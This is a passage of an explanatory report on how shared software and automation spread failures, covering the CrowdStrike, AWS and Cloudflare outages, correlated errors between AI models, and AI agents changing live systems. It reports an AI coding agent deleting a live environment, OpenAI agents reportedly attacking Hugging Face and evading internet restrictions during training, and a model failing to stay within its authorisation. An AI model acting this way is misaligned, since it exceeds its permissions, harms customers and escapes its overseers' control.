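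CrowdStrike sent out content files quickly because they protect against attacks already under way, and every hour of testing leaves customers exposed for longer. But if a file reaches every customer in minutes, a bad file is much more dangerous than a late one.

### Why withdrawing the file was not enough

CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, 78 minutes after releasing it. This protected machines that had been switched off, but not those that had already saved the file to disk. Falcon starts before most of Windows so that it can catch malicious software that also starts early. Each time a crashed machine restarted, Falcon read the file and crashed the machine again, usually before it could download the correction. Some machines did download it in time, and Microsoft advised customers with crashed cloud machines to try restarting them up to 15 times.

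Otherwise, someone had to start the computer in safe mode, which loads only the essential parts of Windows, and delete the file, GeekWire reported. Staff had to repeat this on every computer unless they could automate it, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*. Many companies encrypt their disks, so staff also needed a 48-digit recovery key for each machine, and some companies had stored the keys on servers that had crashed too. The next day Microsoft released a repair tool that ran from a USB stick, but staff still had to visit each machine.

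As with the repair crews in Ukraine, the number of technicians determined how long the outage lasted. At ten minutes a machine, 50 technicians would need 67 hours of continuous work to repair 20,000 computers. CrowdStrike found that about 99 per cent of the usual number of Windows machines were online by 29 July, ten days after the fault, a shortfall within the normal weekly variation.

CrowdStrike rolled back the update on its own servers within 78 minutes, but rollback took days on many of its customers' machines. A company that relies on rollback needs a way to deliver it to machines that no longer start.

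### What limited the damage

The 8.5 million affected machines were less than 1 per cent of those running Windows, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). Most Windows computers ran other security products. Few Chinese companies buy from CrowdStrike, so airports and banks in China mostly carried on as normal. Apple and Linux computers were unaffected because the faulty file was only for Windows. Linux machines were still exposed to other faults in CrowdStrike's software, and in June 2024 the Linux company Red Hat had warned customers that CrowdStrike's Falcon was crashing some of their machines.

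The time of day also limited the damage, though nobody had chosen it for that purpose. CrowdStrike released the file just after midnight in New York, when most American office computers were off, but it was mid-afternoon in Sydney.

However, the share of machines affected is a poor measure of the harm. Microsoft attributed the wide disruption to CrowdStrike's popularity among companies that run critical services. These companies had good reason to fear cyberattacks, and each sensibly bought a well-regarded product to prevent them. Their choices together created a monoculture in the services that people most depend on.

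OSnews traced the claim that Southwest Airlines escaped the outage because it still used Windows 3.1, released in 1992, to a social media post whose author admitted he had been trolling. News sites had supported the claim with a 2022 newspaper article in which a union official said some of Southwest's systems looked as if they had been designed on Windows 95, but he was describing their appearance. Windows 3.1 would have protected the airline because Falcon doesn't run on it, but an airline could also escape by using a current version of Windows with a different security product.

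### Repairs after the outage

CrowdStrike fixed the immediate fault quickly. By 27 July it had added a check on the length of the list and another that compares the number of fields when its engineers build the program. It also began testing each field with specific values as well as wildcards. More importantly, it began releasing content files in stages and let customers decide when to accept them.

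Microsoft's changes address a wider class of fault. In 2025 it began requiring security companies in its partner programme to release updates gradually and monitor the results. It also gave them an early version of a system for running their products outside the kernel, where a fault should be less likely to crash the whole machine. A feature called quick machine recovery lets a computer that can't start connect to Microsoft and download a repair, which would have made many of the technicians' visits in 2024 unnecessary. But it is also another component that huge numbers of machines share, so Microsoft will have to release changes to it very carefully.

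TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reported that the outage started a debate about whether outside companies should have access to the kernel. Microsoft has said that a 2009 agreement with the European Commission obliges it to give competitors the same access as its own security products. Barring only competitors from the kernel would make kernel faults less common but might push more customers towards Microsoft's product, creating a larger monoculture.

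### A cap on what the software maker owes

Fortune 500 companies, the largest American firms by revenue, lost an estimated $5.4 billion, according to Gizmodo. Delta Air Lines cancelled 7,000 flights and put its loss at about $500 million. It sued CrowdStrike in October 2024.

Associated Press' *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024) reported that a lawyer for CrowdStrike argued the company owed Delta less than $10 million, which is at most 2 per cent of the claimed loss. The argument rests on a contract clause that caps CrowdStrike's liability. A lawyer told Security Management, a trade magazine, that most cybersecurity companies exclude or cap damages of this kind.

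Delta's best chance of recovering more is to prove gross negligence, because under Georgia law a contract generally can't protect a company from liability for it. In May 2025 a state judge let Delta pursue that claim, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). Delta argues that testing the file on a single computer would have revealed the fault. The judge had to take Delta's allegations as true at that stage, so her ruling doesn't mean she agreed with them. CrowdStrike replies that Delta refused help and had flawed systems of its own, according to AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage*.

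CrowdStrike's shares also lost more than a third of their value within about two weeks of the update. But they recovered within months, and customers continued to renew about 97 per cent of their subscriptions by value. Anyone who expects incentives to prevent such failures would have to show that this brief loss was enough to change how other software companies test their updates.

The European Union is extending strict liability for defective products to software placed on the market from 9 December 2026. An injured person won't have to prove negligence. The new rules cover death, injury and damage to private property or data, but not a company's lost revenue, so they would not have helped Delta.

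### Mismatched systems as an accidental barrier

Much infrastructure runs on legacy systems, meaning old equipment and software that still work but that nobody would choose today. These systems can limit the spread of failures because they differ so much from one another. A fault or an attack that disables one will often not affect another that uses different hardware, languages and file formats. The connections between them can also be slow. If one system sends another a file each night, or a clerk retypes the figures, people may notice a mistake before it spreads. In Perrow's terms, the systems are loosely coupled, though nobody intended them to be.

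Accidental separation has saved at least one large company. In June 2017 the NotPetya malware destroyed computers throughout the shipping company Maersk, including nearly all the servers that stored its user accounts and access permissions. The journalist Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* that one copy of this data survived in Ghana, where a power cut had taken the server offline before the attack. Maersk used that copy to rebuild its network.

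Variety makes the largest failures smaller, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the average number of machines that fail. Suppose $m$ products have equal shares of a market, and each has a probability $p$ of failing everywhere in a given year. The expected share of machines that fail is

$$m \times p \times \frac{1}{m} = p,$$

however many products there are. With one product, everything fails rarely. With four, a quarter of the machines fail four times as often.

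Variety helps on average if large failures do disproportionate harm. Carreras and colleagues assumed that the cost of a blackout grows as its size to the power 1.5. The same assumption here gives an expected cost proportional to

$$m \times p \times \left(\frac{1}{m}\right)^{1.5} = \frac{p}{\sqrt{m}}.$$

Four products then cause half the expected harm of one. But the advantage disappears if the four smaller suppliers have less money for testing and their products fail twice as often.

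The effect of variety also depends on where it is. Suppose an airline needs five computer systems to fly, and each is down 1 per cent of the time. If they fail independently, at least one is down 4.9 per cent of the time, so the airline is grounded more often than if a shared fault takes them all down together, which would ground it 1 per cent of the time. Passengers benefit when different airlines use different systems, because if one airline's systems fail, another airline can still carry them.

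### Southwest Airlines in December 2022

Nineteen months before the CrowdStrike outage, Southwest had shown how much harm ageing software can do. A winter storm disrupted all the large American airlines shortly before Christmas in 2022. Most recovered within a few days, but Southwest cancelled about 16,900 flights between 21 and 31 December and left more than two million passengers stranded.

The airline's software for reassigning crews could plan around future cancellations but could not reassign crews for flights that had already been disrupted. As cancellations mounted, the company lost track of where its pilots and flight attendants were. Crew members had to phone in their locations, and some waited for hours. Staff then matched crews to aircraft by hand, but new cancellations made their plans obsolete before they could finish. As with the seven terminals at Swanwick, the manual fallback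 had far too little capacity for the work.

Southwest's executives put much of the blame on poor winter preparation, including too little de-icing equipment. That probably explains how the disruption started, but the crew software better explains why it continued after the weather improved. The pilots' union had warned about the company's technology for years.

The crisis cost Southwest more than $1 billion, and the government added a $140 million penalty, most of it as compensation for passengers. This counts against the premise that operators who bear the cost of outages will prevent them. Unlike the power companies in Texas, Southwest bore much of the cost, yet it had put off replacing the software.

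Delta took about five days to recover from the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, longer than its main competitors, partly because its crew-tracking software could not catch up with the cancellations. A lawyer for Microsoft suggested that Delta had failed to modernise its technology. Delta disagreed and said it had invested billions. Both sides were preparing for litigation, so neither account is independent.

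These cases are consistent with the argument for mismatched systems, because an old crew scheduler at one airline did not disable the schedulers at others. They also show that although mismatched systems limit how far a failure spreads between companies, the company with the old system has longer failures of its own. No company has a reason to keep an unreliable system to protect its competitors' customers.

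### Twenty-seven programs for one task

The arithmetic so far holds only if different products fail independently. Software engineers once hoped to get this independence by having separate teams write the same program. In N-version programming, a computer runs several of these versions together and accepts the majority answer. If each of three versions fails once in 1,000 cases and the failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in a million.

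*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, published by Knight and Leveson in 1986, reports the classic test of this assumption. They gave 27 students at two universities the same specification for a simple anti-missile system that had to examine simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million cases and compared the results with those of a program they trusted.

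Six of the programs never failed, and 23 succeeded in more than 99.9 per cent of cases. But two or more failed together in 1,255 cases, when about 127 would be expected if they failed independently, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the software engineering blog Shape of Code. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. Programs from different universities also shared faults, so a common teacher or classroom could not explain them.

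Some students had made the same mistake. For example, to check whether three points lay on a straight line, several programs measured the angle between them. The points are in line if the angle is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot to check for 180.

Programs can also fail together without containing the same mistake, if some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that 90 per cent of inputs are so easy that no program fails on them, and that each program has a 1 per cent chance of failing on the rest. Its overall failure rate is 1 in 1,000, so independence would predict that a pair fails together once in a million cases. The true rate is

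$$0.1 \times 0.01^2 = 0.00001,$$

or once in 100,000. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published the general result in 1985. If $\theta$ is the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on a given input, the chance that two programs both fail is

$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\theta).$$

The variance term is zero only if every input is equally hard. Separating the programmers can't make it zero, because the differences in difficulty come from the task.

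Knight and Leveson had tested only one small task, and most of their programmers had little experience outside university. They concluded that N-version programming could be much less reliable than the theory predicted, but not that it was useless.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems that write and test code. They used the original specification with 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 tests. At least two of the 48 failed together in 429 of the million cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

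Using different programming languages made little difference. Shape of Code counted joint failures within each language and found 424 in Python, 424 in Rust and 426 in Pascal. Since there were only 429 such cases altogether, nearly the same inputs must have caused joint failures in all three. Ron and colleagues traced many of these failures to hard or ambiguous passages in the specification, though Knight and Leveson had not attributed their students' shared faults to the same specification.

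Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 11,844 had no failures, so the other 5,452 must have averaged about 416 each, slightly more than a single program. Variety therefore either prevented every failure or, on average, gave no benefit, and an operator with only one group might not know which until it failed.

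### Do different AI models make different mistakes?

Companies that worry about relying on one AI model can use models from several suppliers, or use one to check another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested how much variety this provides. In one of its datasets, 71 language models had each answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the third expected if they had chosen among the wrong options at random.

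A company could compare two models' answers and investigate whenever they disagree. When both models are wrong, this would catch two-thirds of the errors if they picked their wrong answers at random, but only 40 per cent at the rate of agreement that Kim and colleagues found. Models from the same company or with the same design shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A careful operator who chooses the most accurate models is therefore less likely to catch their shared mistakes by comparing them.

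More recent evidence supports the same conclusion but is harder to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions with known answers, and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. But some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting. If two models both give a fair coin a 50 per cent chance of heads, their errors will be identical on every toss, although neither has made a mistake.

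*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes the wider objection that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one expected. Models that succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones will agree more than chance predicts, even if nothing else connects them. This problem of uneven difficulty, which Eckhardt and Lee described, is a good reason not to blame all shared errors on shared training data. But it offers infrastructure operators little reassurance, because a grid is in equal danger whether two systems fail together because of their training or because the situation was hard, and an emergency is likely to be hard for all of them.

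None of these studies tested AI systems running infrastructure, and exam questions are a poor substitute for control-room work. The studies are still evidence against assuming that a second model is an independent safeguard. An operator would need to measure how often its models fail together on its own tasks.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

Legacy systems survive largely because replacing them is slow and risky. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a rewrite that should take nine months can easily take two years, because the original program keeps changing while engineers write the new one. If AI makes replacement quick and safe, it could within a few years remove the differences between old systems that happen to stop a fault in one from spreading to others.

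A much-discussed example is the rewrite of Bun, a program that runs and packages JavaScript software. Sumner used AI to translate its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust (*Rewriting Bun in Rust*, 2026). At the busiest times, about 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude worked at once, some writing code and others searching it for errors. The work took 11 days and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed a year.

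Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so his account is also good publicity for his employer. But outsiders can check the central claim. Willison (2026), an independent programmer, found the Rust version of Bun in a copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and concluded that the Rust version was running on millions of devices.

The translation introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. One came from a line that looked almost the same in both languages. Zig always ran the instruction inside it, while Rust ran it in test versions but left it out of the version that users received, so a feature could pass its tests and still ship broken. In another, an AI copy left in a temporary value that cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Large projects crashed as a result, though small ones worked normally.

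Sumner had one copy of Claude check another, and this safeguard caught many errors before release. The evidence on correlated errors suggests it would be weakest against mistakes that Claude tends to make. The same weakness applies on a larger scale if many companies use the same few models to replace their old code. Their new systems could look quite different and still fail on the same unusual input.

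Cheap code could also increase variety, though probably only if a regulator or a large customer demanded it. Cost was always the main obstacle to N-version programming, and at $165,000 a version, a large company could afford three. Ron and colleagues' results suggest that this would be worth doing, as long as nobody assumes the versions will fail independently. But a company replacing an old system usually wants to save money and match what its suppliers and customers use, which favours one modern version on a common platform.

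### Why a control system is a harder case

Bun was unusually suitable for this kind of translation because its developers already had a test suite that made more than a million checks and did not depend on the language the program was written in. They could run it as often as they liked and give the AI each failure to fix. Many old control systems have no such tests, and their correct behaviour may depend on a particular sensor, the timing of a particular processor or an undocumented habit of the operators.

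Engineers also can't test every condition on a live grid or railway. They can use a simulator instead, but someone has to build it and show that it matches the real system. If the simulator leaves out the same detail as the new program, the program will pass its tests despite the omission.

A remaining fault would also have different consequences in a protection relay. Bun had one known new fault for every 28,000 lines, and at that rate a protection program of 50,000 lines would have about two. Users found faults in Bun because they ran it every day on many kinds of projects, and the developers could send out a correction. A fault in a relay that protects a power line may stay hidden for years until the right conditions expose it. By then the same program could be in hundreds of substations, and the first sign of trouble might be all of them responding wrongly to the same disturbance.

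AI can help write tests, build simulators and translate code, so these obstacles may shrink. But engineers still need records of past emergencies, or people who remember them, to know what a control system should do in a rare emergency. An operator that replaces several old systems at once also loses the chance to learn from the first before changing the rest. Operators could preserve some of the protection that slow replacement used to give by accident if they replaced one site first, ran it through at least a full year of weather and demand, and kept the old equipment ready in the meantime.

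## Cloud outages, rollback and AI agents that change live systems

Companies that run cloud services change their software many times a day, whereas a relay on a power line may run the same program for decades. These companies accept that some changes will be faulty and rely on quickly noticing and undoing them. In two large outages in the autumn of 2025, undoing the damage took hours. AI now makes this approach harder, because engineers use it to write many more changes. Some also let AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks on their own, change live systems directly.

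### An empty address record

On 20 October 2025, Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia had an outage that lasted more than 14 hours. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division, promises to publish an account of every outage that affects many customers. Its account of this one, *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, is the main source here.

DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services use to keep track of their own work. Programs find it through the Domain Name System, the internet's directory, which turns a name into the numerical addresses of machines that can answer. AWS constantly adds and removes machines, so it had automated updates to DynamoDB's entries in the directory. One program, the Planner, regularly produced a new list of machines. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the latest list into effect. The copies ran in separate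 locations so the work would continue if one failed.

The fault was a race condition, in which the result depends on which of two processes finishes first.

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force, then ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner kept producing newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them.
3. The first Enactor finally reached DynamoDB's main record and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its earlier check was by now out of date.
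4. The second Enactor began its routine clean-up and deleted very old plans, including the one that had just come into force.

DynamoDB's record now contained no addresses. The deletion also prevented every Enactor from applying any plan, so engineers had to repair the record by hand. This supports Perrow's objection to redundancy, because the fault could occur only when two Enactors were working at once.

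### Twelve hours after the repair

The record became empty at 23:48 Pacific time on 19 October. Engineers identified the cause within 50 minutes and had restored the addresses by 02:25, but customers had trouble for almost 12 more hours.

Most of the delay came from backlogs. The system that starts new virtual computers for AWS customers has to renew a lease, a temporary record of control, on each physical server every few minutes. It needs the DynamoDB database to do this, so leases expired during the outage. When DynamoDB returned, the system tried to renew them all at once. Attempts timed out before they could finish, and each failure added another attempt to the queue.

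If a queue contains $L$ requests and the system handles $c$ a minute, a new request waits $L/c$ minutes. It succeeds only if

$$\frac{L}{c} < T,$$

where $T$ is the time before it expires. A system that handles 1,000 requests a minute and gives up on each after five minutes can cope with a queue of 5,000. With 100,000 waiting, a new request reaches the front after 100 minutes, long after it has expired, and the system spends nearly all its effort on work it will have to repeat. Fixing the original fault does not shorten the queue.

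AWS had no established procedure for this situation. Its engineers eventually limited new work and restarted selected machines to clear their queues, and the leases were back by 05:28. Grid operators restarting a dead network similarly reconnect customers in small steps.

The next backlog was in sending network settings to new machines. Load balancers, which distribute traffic among machines, began using some machines before their settings had arrived. Automatic health checks then reported healthy equipment as faulty. The checks became overloaded and triggered an automatic failover that took working capacity out of service. Engineers stopped this at 09:36 by switching off the failover.

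AWS had seen this pattern before. Its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes a September 2015 failure of the same database, in which servers that could not get data in time kept resending requests and overloaded the service that supplied it. In December 2021, an automated program meant to make Amazon's network more reliable set off a surge of traffic that blocked customers, Fortune (2021) reported. Each overload was in a different component, so repairing the previous one did little to prevent the next.

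After the 2025 outage, AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition. It also promised to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove, to test recovery of the lease system, and to limit incoming work in another system based on queue length. These three measures are more valuable than fixing the race condition because they would help regardless of which fault started an outage.

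### Cloudflare's oversized file

Four weeks later, on 18 November, many websites became unreachable for about three hours because of a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic between websites and their visitors and blocks attacks. Cloudflare (2025) explained that a change to database permissions had caused a query to return duplicate entries. These went into a file that its software uses to recognise automated visitors. The file normally lists about 60 characteristics, but the duplicates pushed it over the software's limit of 200, and the software crashed.

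Cloudflare was changing the database gradually, as good practice recommends. But the query ran every five minutes, and the file it produced went to the whole network. The file was good or bad depending on which part of the database had produced it, so the network failed, recovered and failed again. Engineers suspected an attack. By coincidence, Cloudflare's status page, which ran on another company's equipment, went down too. The engineers took about two hours to become confident that the file was to blame and almost another hour to replace it with an old version.

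Cloudflare announced that it would check its own files as strictly as files from customers, add switches for turning off a feature everywhere, stop error reports from overwhelming its machines, and review how each part of its traffic software fails. CrowdStrike had added similar file checks 16 months earlier, after one of its own files crashed its customers' computers, so Cloudflare could have learned from that outage instead of its own.

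The four changes did not include a staged rollout for such files. ThousandEyes, a network monitoring company, notes that Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December. Cloudflare said this outage came from a change sent through a configuration system that updated its whole network within seconds, and that it was already reviewing that system because of the November outage.

### How the usual safeguards fail

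A staged rollout, which sends a change to a few machines first, works well for faults that appear at once but can miss rare ones. Suppose a change makes each machine crash once in 10,000 hours on average. If engineers try it on 100 machines for an hour, they have about a 1 per cent chance of seeing a crash. The same change would cause about 100 crashes an hour on a million machines. A larger or longer trial would find the fault, but it would delay every good change.

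Automatic rollback restores a program's previous version when errors rise after a release, so it helps only when the failing program is the one that was just released. Cloudflare's traffic software crashed because of a change to a database, so restoring an older version of that software would not have fixed the fault. At AWS, a race condition had been hidden in the automation until the timing of events triggered it, and the company's summary mentions no new release to undo.

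Isolation between regions means running copies of a service in separate places so that a fault in one does not reach the others. It contained much of the AWS outage, and customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could still use them, although those copies fell out of sync with Virginia. But customers everywhere who used one AWS data-analysis service lost a common way of signing in, because the service checked their identities in Virginia. AWS's support centre moved to another region as planned, yet customers still could not open support cases. The centre was designed to bypass an account database if the database failed to respond, but the database responded with wrong information. The outage also took down the messaging service Signal for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*.

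### More changes than people can review

All three safeguards work better when someone has already caught the worst mistakes. Software companies usually have a colleague review each proposed change, called a pull request, before adding it to the main code.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double their output within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the figure for early 2025. After allowing for changes that affected everyone at the company, He, Agarwal and colleagues estimated that using AI had raised a developer's output to about 1.46 times its earlier level.

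Quality seemed to hold. Developers merged 85 per cent of pull requests into the main code, down only slightly from 91, and the share that reverted (undid) an earlier change did not rise. But the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests and only 1.5 times as many reviewers. At least one person reviewed 68 per cent of pull requests, down from 89, while AI reviewed 84 per cent, up from about 19. People commented on about 21 per cent, down from 39.

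The number of pull requests without human review has grown faster than their share, because total volume also grew. For every 100 pull requests the company had before the mandate, it now has 310. About 99 of those 310 have no human review, compared with about 11 of the original 100, which is roughly nine times as many.

The steady revert rate is also less reassuring for a live service than for a code library. If a company makes $N$ changes a month and a fraction $q$ of them are harmful, it must deal with $Nq$ harmful changes a month. If $N$ triples and $q$ stays the same, the number of emergencies triples too, unless testing or rollout improves. He and colleagues caution that reverts miss many defects and incidents, and they interpret their results only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

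One of their findings suggests that older infrastructure may change more slowly. Using AI raised output by about 44 per cent in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12 per cent in older ones, an increase too small to distinguish from chance.

Review has declined elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80 per cent of changes made without AI, and the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes made with AI. By June 2026, comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36 per cent of their early-2024 level for AI-assisted changes and to 46 per cent for other changes. In the open-source projects covered by *On Autopilot?* (2026), developers closed most changes made jointly by people and AI without any explicit review.

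AI reviewers may catch mistakes that a tired colleague would miss, though they probably share some of the AI author's blind spots.

### Amazon's disputed incidents

In early 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that an AI agent had caused an outage at AWS. According to The Decoder, four people told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, change a customer-facing system in December 2025. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Employees also described a second incident involving another Amazon AI tool.

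Amazon published a rebuttal that GeekWire called unusually pointed. The company blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls. It said the interruption had affected one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and had prompted no customer inquiries. It called the report of a second AWS incident entirely false.

The dispute over the December outage is mainly about what counts as the cause. AWS did not deny that AI tools were involved but called their involvement a coincidence, according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same access could have deleted the same system. But most engineers would probably hesitate before deleting a system that customers were using, and an AI tool might not, so access limits matter more for the tool. Amazon afterwards required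 a second person to review access to live systems.

In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in one week, including one that kept customers from checking out for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes press reports that an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor and that someone deleted the reference before a meeting. Amazon replied that AI was involved in only one incident, in which an engineer followed bad advice an AI tool drew from an outdated internal page, and that none involved AI-written code.

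Reports about new review rules also conflict. Fortune (2026) reported a plan for senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by less experienced colleagues. Amazon said it had introduced no new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools. NDTV, citing Business Insider, then described a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 critical systems, in which engineers had to document each change and get two reviews. The reset would be consistent with Amazon's denial if it applied to every change, whether or not the engineer had used AI. The added documentation and reviews would also take up some of the time that AI had saved.

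### A cascade of agents, in fiction

The damage in December 2025 stayed inside one service at one company. *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, an essay on security specialist Bruce Schneier's website, Schneier on Security, opens with an explicitly fictional disaster in July 2028 that spreads from one industry to another.

| Step in the fictional disaster | Closest precedent |
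|---|---|
| A small bug stops a provider that many services depend on | AWS and Cloudflare in 2025 |
| Companies' agents automatically start servers at other cloud firms | Automatic failover, though usually within one provider |
| Agents at those firms mistake the rush for an attack and lock customers out | Google's automatic checks froze Baltimore's new email accounts in 2019 |
| Companies switch to their own servers, and agents at power utilities respond to the extra demand with blackouts | No close precedent |
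| Driverless cars stop and block the streets | Waymo cars stalled in San Francisco during a power cut in December 2025 |
| Small investors' trading agents feed a market panic | Professional firms' automated trading in the Flash Crash of 2010 |

The electrical step is the least plausible. If a busy server draws 250 watts more than an idle one, about 9 million idle servers would have to start work at once to use up the 2,300 megawatts Texas kept in reserve in 2021. Meanwhile, servers at the failed provider would be doing less work and using less power. A grid already short of power would be easier to destabilize, but the essay does not describe one.

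The mistaken defence against an attack is much more plausible, because both people and simple programs have made that mistake. Whether it would spread depends on how much new trouble each reaction causes. Suppose that every 100 customers who lose service cause another $100g$ to lose it elsewhere, and that each new group does the same. The total is then the original number multiplied by

$$1 + g + g^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-g}$$

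if $g$ is less than 1. With $g$ at 0.5 the failure doubles, and with $g$ at 0.9 it grows tenfold. At 1 or above it continues until customers run out or something stops it. Nobody has measured $g$ for AI agents running infrastructure. Spare capacity lowers it, and agents that all react in the same way at the same moment raise it.

*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, calls this cross-system cascade risk. It recommends "bounded deployment", which means giving an AI system narrow permissions, isolating it, keeping a way to undo its actions and requiring human approval at set points. In the fictional disaster, human approval would slow the agents that move work between clouds, but it would also lengthen ordinary outages, so companies would be tempted to remove it.

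### Trading halts that need no human decision

Stock markets have safeguards that act as fast as the trading programs they restrain. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by about 9 per cent from the previous day's close and recovered most of the loss within minutes. The staffs of the two federal market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, published *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* that September. They traced the plunge to an automated program selling about $4.1 billion of futures contracts, which are bets on the future level of share prices. Other automated traders bought the contracts and quickly sold them again.

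At 14:45:28 the Chicago exchange's computers paused trading in the contract for five seconds, because filling the waiting orders would have moved the price too far. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise. The exchanges had no common pause of this kind for individual shares, and some shares briefly traded for a penny. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

Market-wide trading halts already existed, but the first took effect only after a 10 per cent fall, and prices had not fallen quite that far. Regulators approved pauses for individual shares within weeks, and by 2013 they had replaced both the market-wide and the single-share rules.

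| What triggers the halt | What happens |
|---|---|
| A share's price stays for 15 seconds at the edge of a band around its recent average, usually 5 per cent either way for large companies and 10 per cent for most others | Trading in that share pauses for five minutes |
| The S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent from the previous close | All share trading stops for 15 minutes |
| It falls 13 per cent | Trading stops for another 15 minutes |
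| It falls 20 per cent | The market closes for the day |

The 7 and 13 per cent halts do not apply after 15:25, shortly before the normal close.

The 7 per cent rule halted trading on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. Each time, trading resumed in an orderly way and the index never reached the second threshold. This is good evidence that the rule did no harm in a crisis, but weaker evidence that it prevented a collapse, because nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without it.

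Trading pauses for single shares worked less well on 24 August 2015, when there were nearly 1,300 of them across more than 470 shares and funds. Many of the funds held shares that had also stopped trading, so traders could not tell what those funds were worth. Some of these funds fell much further than the shares they held.

Trading halts worked less well in China. In January 2016 it introduced a rule that paused stock trading for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 per cent fall. Investors who saw the first halt hurried to sell before the second. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, and regulators suspended the rule. Setting thresholds too close together can therefore cause the rush to sell that they are meant to prevent.

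A similar rule could limit how quickly AI agents move work or remove capacity. AWS's promised limit on its load balancers is a small example. But a power grid or a hospital's computers can't safely stop for 15 minutes, as a stock exchange can without damaging what people own. Cloud companies would therefore have to slow new requests while keeping existing services running, because the fictional cascade spreads when everyone is locked out.

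### Two pauses in one summer

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training after incidents in 2026. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models, according to its technical report of August 2026. The attack had ended a week earlier. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). After incidents during badly configured tests, Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused higher-risk training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

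On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI allowed the large run to start, another of its agents got round restrictions on internet access during training. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped the affected run and announced a wider pause covering its most capable models. Associated Press instead linked that pause to incidents over the summer. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorisation in internal tests.

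OpenAI and Anthropic gave up time and probably revenue, which fits the claim that companies respond to serious incidents. But OpenAI's first round of repairs did not prevent another incident within weeks. The shelved release is more encouraging, because OpenAI acted on a test result before the public had the model. OpenAI has said it will resume training only when it is confident in its additional safeguards, so the company that loses time and probably revenue by waiting will also decide when the safeguards are good enough.

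## Safety certification and long-lived equipment as limits on automation

A company that wants to put new software into an airliner or a nuclear reactor must first convince a regulator that it is safe, whereas OpenAI can decide for itself when its safeguards are good enough. This safety certification depends on evidence that engineers produce before anyone relies on the system. Certification can take years, and the equipment it covers often stays in service for decades. Both should slow the spread of AI into the places where its mistakes would do the most harm.

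### What engineers have to prove

An aircraft maker first lists the ways each function could fail and how bad the result would be. Worse failures have to be rarer, and software that could cause them needs a stricter development process. That process usually follows DO-178C, a standard that American and European regulators accept.

| Worst effect of a failure | At most about once in | Software level | What tests must exercise |
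|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: usually loss of the aircraft | 1 billion flight hours | A | Every statement and branch, and every condition within a branch |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injury to a few people | 10 million | B | Every statement and branch |
| Major: a much heavier workload for the crew | 100,000 | C | Every statement |
| Minor: slight inconvenience | 1,000 | D | No set amount |

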